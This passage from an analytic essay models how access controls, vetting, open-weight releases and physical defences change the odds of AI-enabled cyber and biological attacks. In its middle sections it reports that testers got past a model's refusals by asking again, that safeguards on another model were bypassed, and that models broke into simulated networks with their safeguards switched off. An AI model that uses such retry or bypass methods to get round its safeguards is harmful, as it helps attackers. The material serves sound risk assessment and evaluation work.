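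Physical defences avoid this delay only if people install them beforehand. Esvelt estimates that protective equipment for essential workers would cost less than $300 per person. If that means per worker, equipping ten million workers would cost up to $3 billion. Germicidal lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for every 100 square metres at 2022 prices. If ten people work in that space, the lamps cost $1,000 to $2,000 per worker, while common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker. To pay for themselves, the lamps would have to prevent at least half of all these infections, a total that includes those people catch at home.

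Esvelt hopes that much more efficient LEDs will lower the price. He also wrote that nobody had yet tested how much the lamps reduce transmission between people, and that regulators wanted more safety studies before allowing brighter lamps.

### Several attacks at once

A defence that can contain one outbreak may fail against several. Gopal and colleagues warn that a deliberate attack could involve several diseases in many places, which would multiply the work of responding and leave less time to do it. Esvelt thinks even the harshest lockdowns might not contain all the outbreaks.

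Suppose a country can cope with two outbreaks at a time but not three, and that each attack causes one outbreak. The table shows how the chance of overload depends on the number of attacks expected in the time it takes to contain an outbreak.

| Expected attacks | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.1% |

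The first tenfold cut in N still leaves an attack very likely, but it gives the country a two-thirds chance of coping with the attacks that occur. The second cut practically rules out overload. Limited defences therefore make it more useful to reduce the number of attackers, and the two policies work better together than either alone.

This benefit shrinks if one attacker can cause several outbreaks. If every successful attack caused three outbreaks, a single success would overload the country's defences, and the chance of overload after the first cut would be 86% instead of 32%.

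Defences that work against many diseases cope with simultaneous attacks better than defences specific to one. Each new disease needs its own vaccine and often its own test, so three new diseases require about three times the work. A good respirator or a well-ventilated room protects against all airborne diseases, and sequencing can detect several diseases as easily as one.

### Defences in 2026

Britain announced several investments in October 2026. The largest was £580 million for a biological defence laboratory and other modernisation at Porton Down, a military research site (Cazalet, *Project Andromeda*, 2026). The government also plans an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and develop vaccines (Moon, *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). The state will contribute £100 million to the lab, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic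 have pledged up to £200 million between them (The News International, *World’s first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics*, 2026). A further £33.2 million will pay for eight vaccine projects (Department of Health and Social Care, *£33.2m to protect public from future epidemics and pandemics*, 2026).

The stated aims of the new lab and the vaccine projects are mainly detection and medicine. Esvelt supports both, but argues that only preventing infection is reliable against a fast epidemic. At his maximum price, the AI lab's full £300 million (about $400 million) would buy roughly an eighth of the protective equipment needed for ten million essential workers.

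Buterin's fund, Balvi, has paid for an open-source Covid vaccine that any country could manufacture. MEXC's *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026) reported in March that the vaccine was heading for clinical trials in Australia. Buterin presented it as an example of d/acc, though it does not yet protect anyone.

At the World Health Summit in October, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as a core part of national security, and to stop treating it as optional health spending that they can cut when no epidemic is under way (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*).

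## Access controls on AI models: how many tenfold cuts are needed

Defences against a new kind of attack can take years to build. In the meantime, governments and AI companies can limit who uses the AI models that make the attack easier. A government can require users to have a licence, and a company can check its customers' identities before giving them access. A company can also withhold a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, so that people can use the model only through the company's servers. If the company publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone can download and run it, and the company can't withdraw the copies.

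All of these controls are meant to lower N, the number of capable actors. A control that stops 90% of them amounts to one tenfold cut, if those who get past it are no more dangerous than those it stops. Stopping 99% amounts to two tenfold cuts, and 99.9% to three.

### Five cuts from a thousand expected successes

Suppose that a model would lead to 1,000 successful attacks if everyone could use it.

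| Share of capable actors stopped | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | about 100% |
| 90% | 100 | about 100% |
| 99% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 1% |

The first two tenfold cuts prevent 990 of the 1,000 expected successes. They hardly change the probability of at least one success, but the later cuts depend on them.

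Judging controls one at a time is therefore misleading. Four independent controls that each stop 90% of attackers would together lower the chance of at least one success to 9.5%. A government that tried any one of them alone would see no effect and might drop it, but the same control would lower the chance by 54 percentage points if the other three were already in place.

Getting from x expected successes to a target probability t takes

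log₁₀(x / −ln(1 − t))

tenfold cuts. For a target of 10%, that is about four cuts from 1,000 expected successes and two from ten.

Two controls that would each stop 90% of attackers on their own will together stop 99% only if they work independently. Suppose the controls are an identity check and monitoring. The people who get past the identity check may be unusually careful, so monitoring might catch only half of them. The two controls would then stop 95% of attackers. If ten successes were expected without any controls, the chance of at least one would be 39%, instead of the 9.5% expected from independent controls.

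Companies also train models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to help with forbidden attacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting through 8.5% of requests is slightly more than a tenfold cut in requests, but it may cut the number of people who get help by much less, because each person can send many requests. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of at least one success, and someone who tried thirty times would have a 93% chance.

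When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the refusals by asking again a few times, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts that it considers risky. These limits come closer to a real cut in N, because they restrict people rather than single requests.

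### A second way in

Controls on one model do little if attackers can use another. Suppose a restricted model and an open-weight model each contribute the same number of expected successes. The table compares a case with many expected successes to one with few.

| Policy | Five expected from each model | 0.05 expected from each model |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| Tenfold cut in users of the restricted model | 99.6% | 5.4% |
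| Restricted model shut down | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| Tenfold cut in users of both | 63% | 1% |

If attackers using each model are expected to succeed five times, even shutting down the restricted model lowers the probability of at least one success by less than a percentage point. A tenfold cut in attackers using the restricted model removes 44% of the risk when the expected number of successes is 0.05 for each model. Imperfect access controls are therefore most useful against attacks that few people would attempt.

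The size of the leak also limits how much tighter controls can achieve. If a tenth of the expected successes come from a model that nobody controls, controls on other models can produce at most one tenfold cut, or at most two if the share is a hundredth.

These figures assume that people who lose access to the restricted model give up. If half of them switched to the open-weight model and did equally well with it, 7.75 of the original ten expected successes would remain, and the probability of at least one success would be 99.96%.

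### How much restriction is enough

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far a company would have to restrict access to a model that is good at hacking. AI companies differ in how they define the danger levels that trigger extra safeguards, so their promises are hard to compare. The article proposes expected harm per year as a common measure.

It starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, and divides that total among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, it estimates how many attempts a publicly available model would add, then multiplies that number by the chance of success and the harm per success. The example uses a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. The baseline is 80 million phishing attempts a year, and the model adds 20%, or 16 million. If 12% of those succeed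 and each costs the victim $10,000, the added harm is $19.2 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm is $67.9 billion.

The last step multiplies this harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model.

| Release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year | Tenfold cuts compared with public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $136 billion | none, the harm doubles |
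| Public access through company servers | 1 | $68 billion | 0 |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39 billion | 0.2 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.3 billion | 2.3 |
| Company staff only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion | over 3.8 |

The factor for vetted access is lowest for unskilled criminals and highest for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, the company would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, which is 1.8 tenfold cuts. The $1 billion figure comes from a Californian law, where that much damage from a single incident is one definition of a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues use it only as a rough reference for yearly harm.

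They break the exposure factor into the product of four numbers (how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection), plus a term for leakage. Because leakage is added separately, strict vetting can't reduce it. If each of the four numbers were 30%, their product would be 0.8%, well within the 1.5% target. With leakage of 2%, the total would be 2.8%, and lowering the four numbers could not bring it within the target.

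The exposure factors are the weakest part of the model. Anterola and colleagues say the factors are their own uncited guesses and want independent auditors to measure them. They are more confident that public access would add over $1 billion in harm a year, because this holds even if the baseline is only $100 billion. But the model leaves out any benefit from defenders' use of AI. Cheap mass attacks such as phishing account for 73% of the added harm, and Anterola and colleagues think defenders' AI is most mature against these attacks.

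### Where the linear rule fails

The linear rule, which multiplies harm by exposure, works for most cybercrime because the harm is additive, as with ransomware losses. For harm that can happen only once, the rule can greatly overstate the benefit of restriction. The next table assumes that restriction cuts exposure to 1.5% of its level under public access. Under the linear rule, this cut always removes 98.5% of the expected harm.

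| Expected successes with public access | Chance of at least one | Chance after the restriction | Share of one-time harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.15% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 14% | 86% |
| 100 | about 100% | 78% | 22% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | about 100% | almost none |

The rule is nearly exact in the first row but useless in the last. Using it can also lead to overestimating the danger of publishing weights, because doubling exposure nearly doubles a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, to 18%, but hardly changes a chance of 99.995%.

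For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues propose the same multiplication but give no figures for the number of attacks or the deaths per attack, because they find the evidence too thin. If Righetti's central estimate of 0.11 expected epidemics in ten years is about right, the linear rule would work well for these attacks too.

### When nearly every attempt succeeds

In most of the earlier examples, each attacker had a small chance of success, so saturation required many attackers. With a very capable model, a few attackers could be enough.

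AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. Both OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every run they completed, although nobody had planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

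The conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The success rate against a real, defended company would be lower, and users of the public version would also have to get past its safeguards.

If the true success rate under these conditions were 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be 5%, and it would be smaller at any lower rate. The next table uses 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and the observed rates for three earlier models, which attacked easier simulated networks. N is the number of people who have access and attack, each making one attempt on a different network.

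| Model | Successful runs | Chance of at least one success with ten attackers | With one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 65% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 89% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 99.99% | 60% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | over 99.999% | 78% |

(The result for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes from Forkast, and those for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview from Anterola and colleagues.)

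Cutting the number of attackers from ten to one lowers the probability that at least one succeeds by 69 percentage points with GPT-5.5 but by only 22 with GPT-6.2 Astra, because a single attacker using Astra is likely to succeed. Getting that probability below 10% with Astra would require a better than 87% chance that nobody who wanted to attack had access. However, a break-in at one company usually harms only that company and its customers, so the same tenfold cut would still prevent about nine tenths of the damage.

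At $50 a run, one remaining attacker could easily make as many attempts as the original ten. Anterola and colleagues warn that the number of attacks may come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many people want to attack. Access controls would then have to limit how much each person can use a model, as well as who can use it.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Withholding weights keeps a capability scarce only until an open-weight model matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding the first public closed model to reach each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

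The gap seems to be wider for hacking. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) used a different measure and reported a gap at the upper end of AISI's July range. Together, the two results do not show that the gap is still shrinking.

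A single figure for the gap can also hide large differences between tasks. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Fortune (2026) called it a Mythos-level model that had arrived months early. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested it for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reported that on 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

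An older or weaker model can still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October test in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, produced working attacks on the Firefox browser from published security fixes that users had not yet received. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to produce.

If the gap for cyberattacks stays at four to seven months, open-weight models will match the Astra result in the first half of 2027. AISI cautioned in July that past gaps do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

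Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot tried to make the model less dangerous before publishing its weights by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained with the material solved 90.5%. The earlier K3 had solved 33.3%.

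The removal therefore lowered the success rate by about a tenth, which is far from a tenfold cut. It did serve Moonshot's stated aim of not advancing what freely available models can do. Moonshot found that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash already scored 85.7%, so the removal kept its own model from setting a new record for open models. But attackers could use the DeepSeek model instead, so the removal probably stopped few of them.

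Commercial demand makes open weights harder to restrict. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) called the summer of 2026 a breakout period for open models and judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for other businesses, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. This total includes models from every country, so it doesn't show how much American firms use Chinese ones, but a ban on Chinese weights would still affect many ordinary businesses as well as attackers.

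### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that even rival states share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, as they do with nuclear and chemical weapons. It proposes three kinds of control. Governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from supplying them to terrorists and small hostile states. Companies would protect their models' weights from theft. They would also detect and block malicious use, much as sellers of synthetic DNA screen orders for known pathogens.

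The case for access controls on AI models is strongest where few people would attempt an attack, as with engineered epidemics, because even a control that stops half of the capable people removes about half of the risk.

The three controls also cover each other's weaknesses. Checks on customers are useless if someone steals the weights and publishes them. Suppose four tenfold cuts have lowered the chance of a successful attack to 9.5%, but there is also a 10% chance of such a theft, after which a successful attack is certain. The overall probability is 19%. A fifth tenfold cut in the number of customers who could attack would lower it only to 11%, and protecting the weights would lower it by about as much.

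Controlling access to chips may still help after a model's weights are public. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Most people who want to use such a model have to rent computing power, and the companies that rent it out could check their customers. This protection will weaken as hardware improves and smaller models become more capable.

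### The case that diffusion soon defeats it

Toner expects controls to become more intrusive as a capability gets cheaper, and so do Kapoor and Narayanan. Some of the price differences in 2026 support them. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model didn't get as far into the network, but its price shows how little money an attacker may need once a capable open model exists.

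One country's controls may also achieve little. Fortune reports that the American government temporarily put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. It also told OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners at first. Neither measure could stop a Chinese company from publishing Kimi K3. According to Fortune, K3 might lead the government to loosen its controls so that American companies could stay ahead, or to act more harshly against Chinese companies. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by September the government had debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

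The two routes may be linked, however. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies of illicitly training their own models on the outputs of its models, a practice called distillation. If distillation explains much of their progress, stricter controls on access to the leading models would also delay the open-weight ones, reducing the danger from both. The delay would be short if these companies could have made the same progress on their own.

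Even an access control that is certain to fail after a few months can be valuable if defenders use the time. Suppose public access to a capability would lead to five successful attacks a year, and open-weight models match that capability after six months. Suppose also that an access control stops 99% of attackers until then, and that defenders use the six months to prepare a defence that makes every later attack ten times less likely to succeed.

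| Policy | Expected successes in two years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 99.995% |
| Access control only | 7.5 | 99.95% |
| Defence only | 3.25 | 96% |
| Both | 0.8 | 54% |

The access control barely lowers the probability on its own, but lowers it by 42 percentage points when the defence will soon be ready. AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. This is a reason to prefer vetted access over keeping a model entirely inside the company, since vetted access would let the people who repair software find flaws before attackers do. If the defence took two years to prepare, a six-month delay would end long before it was ready.
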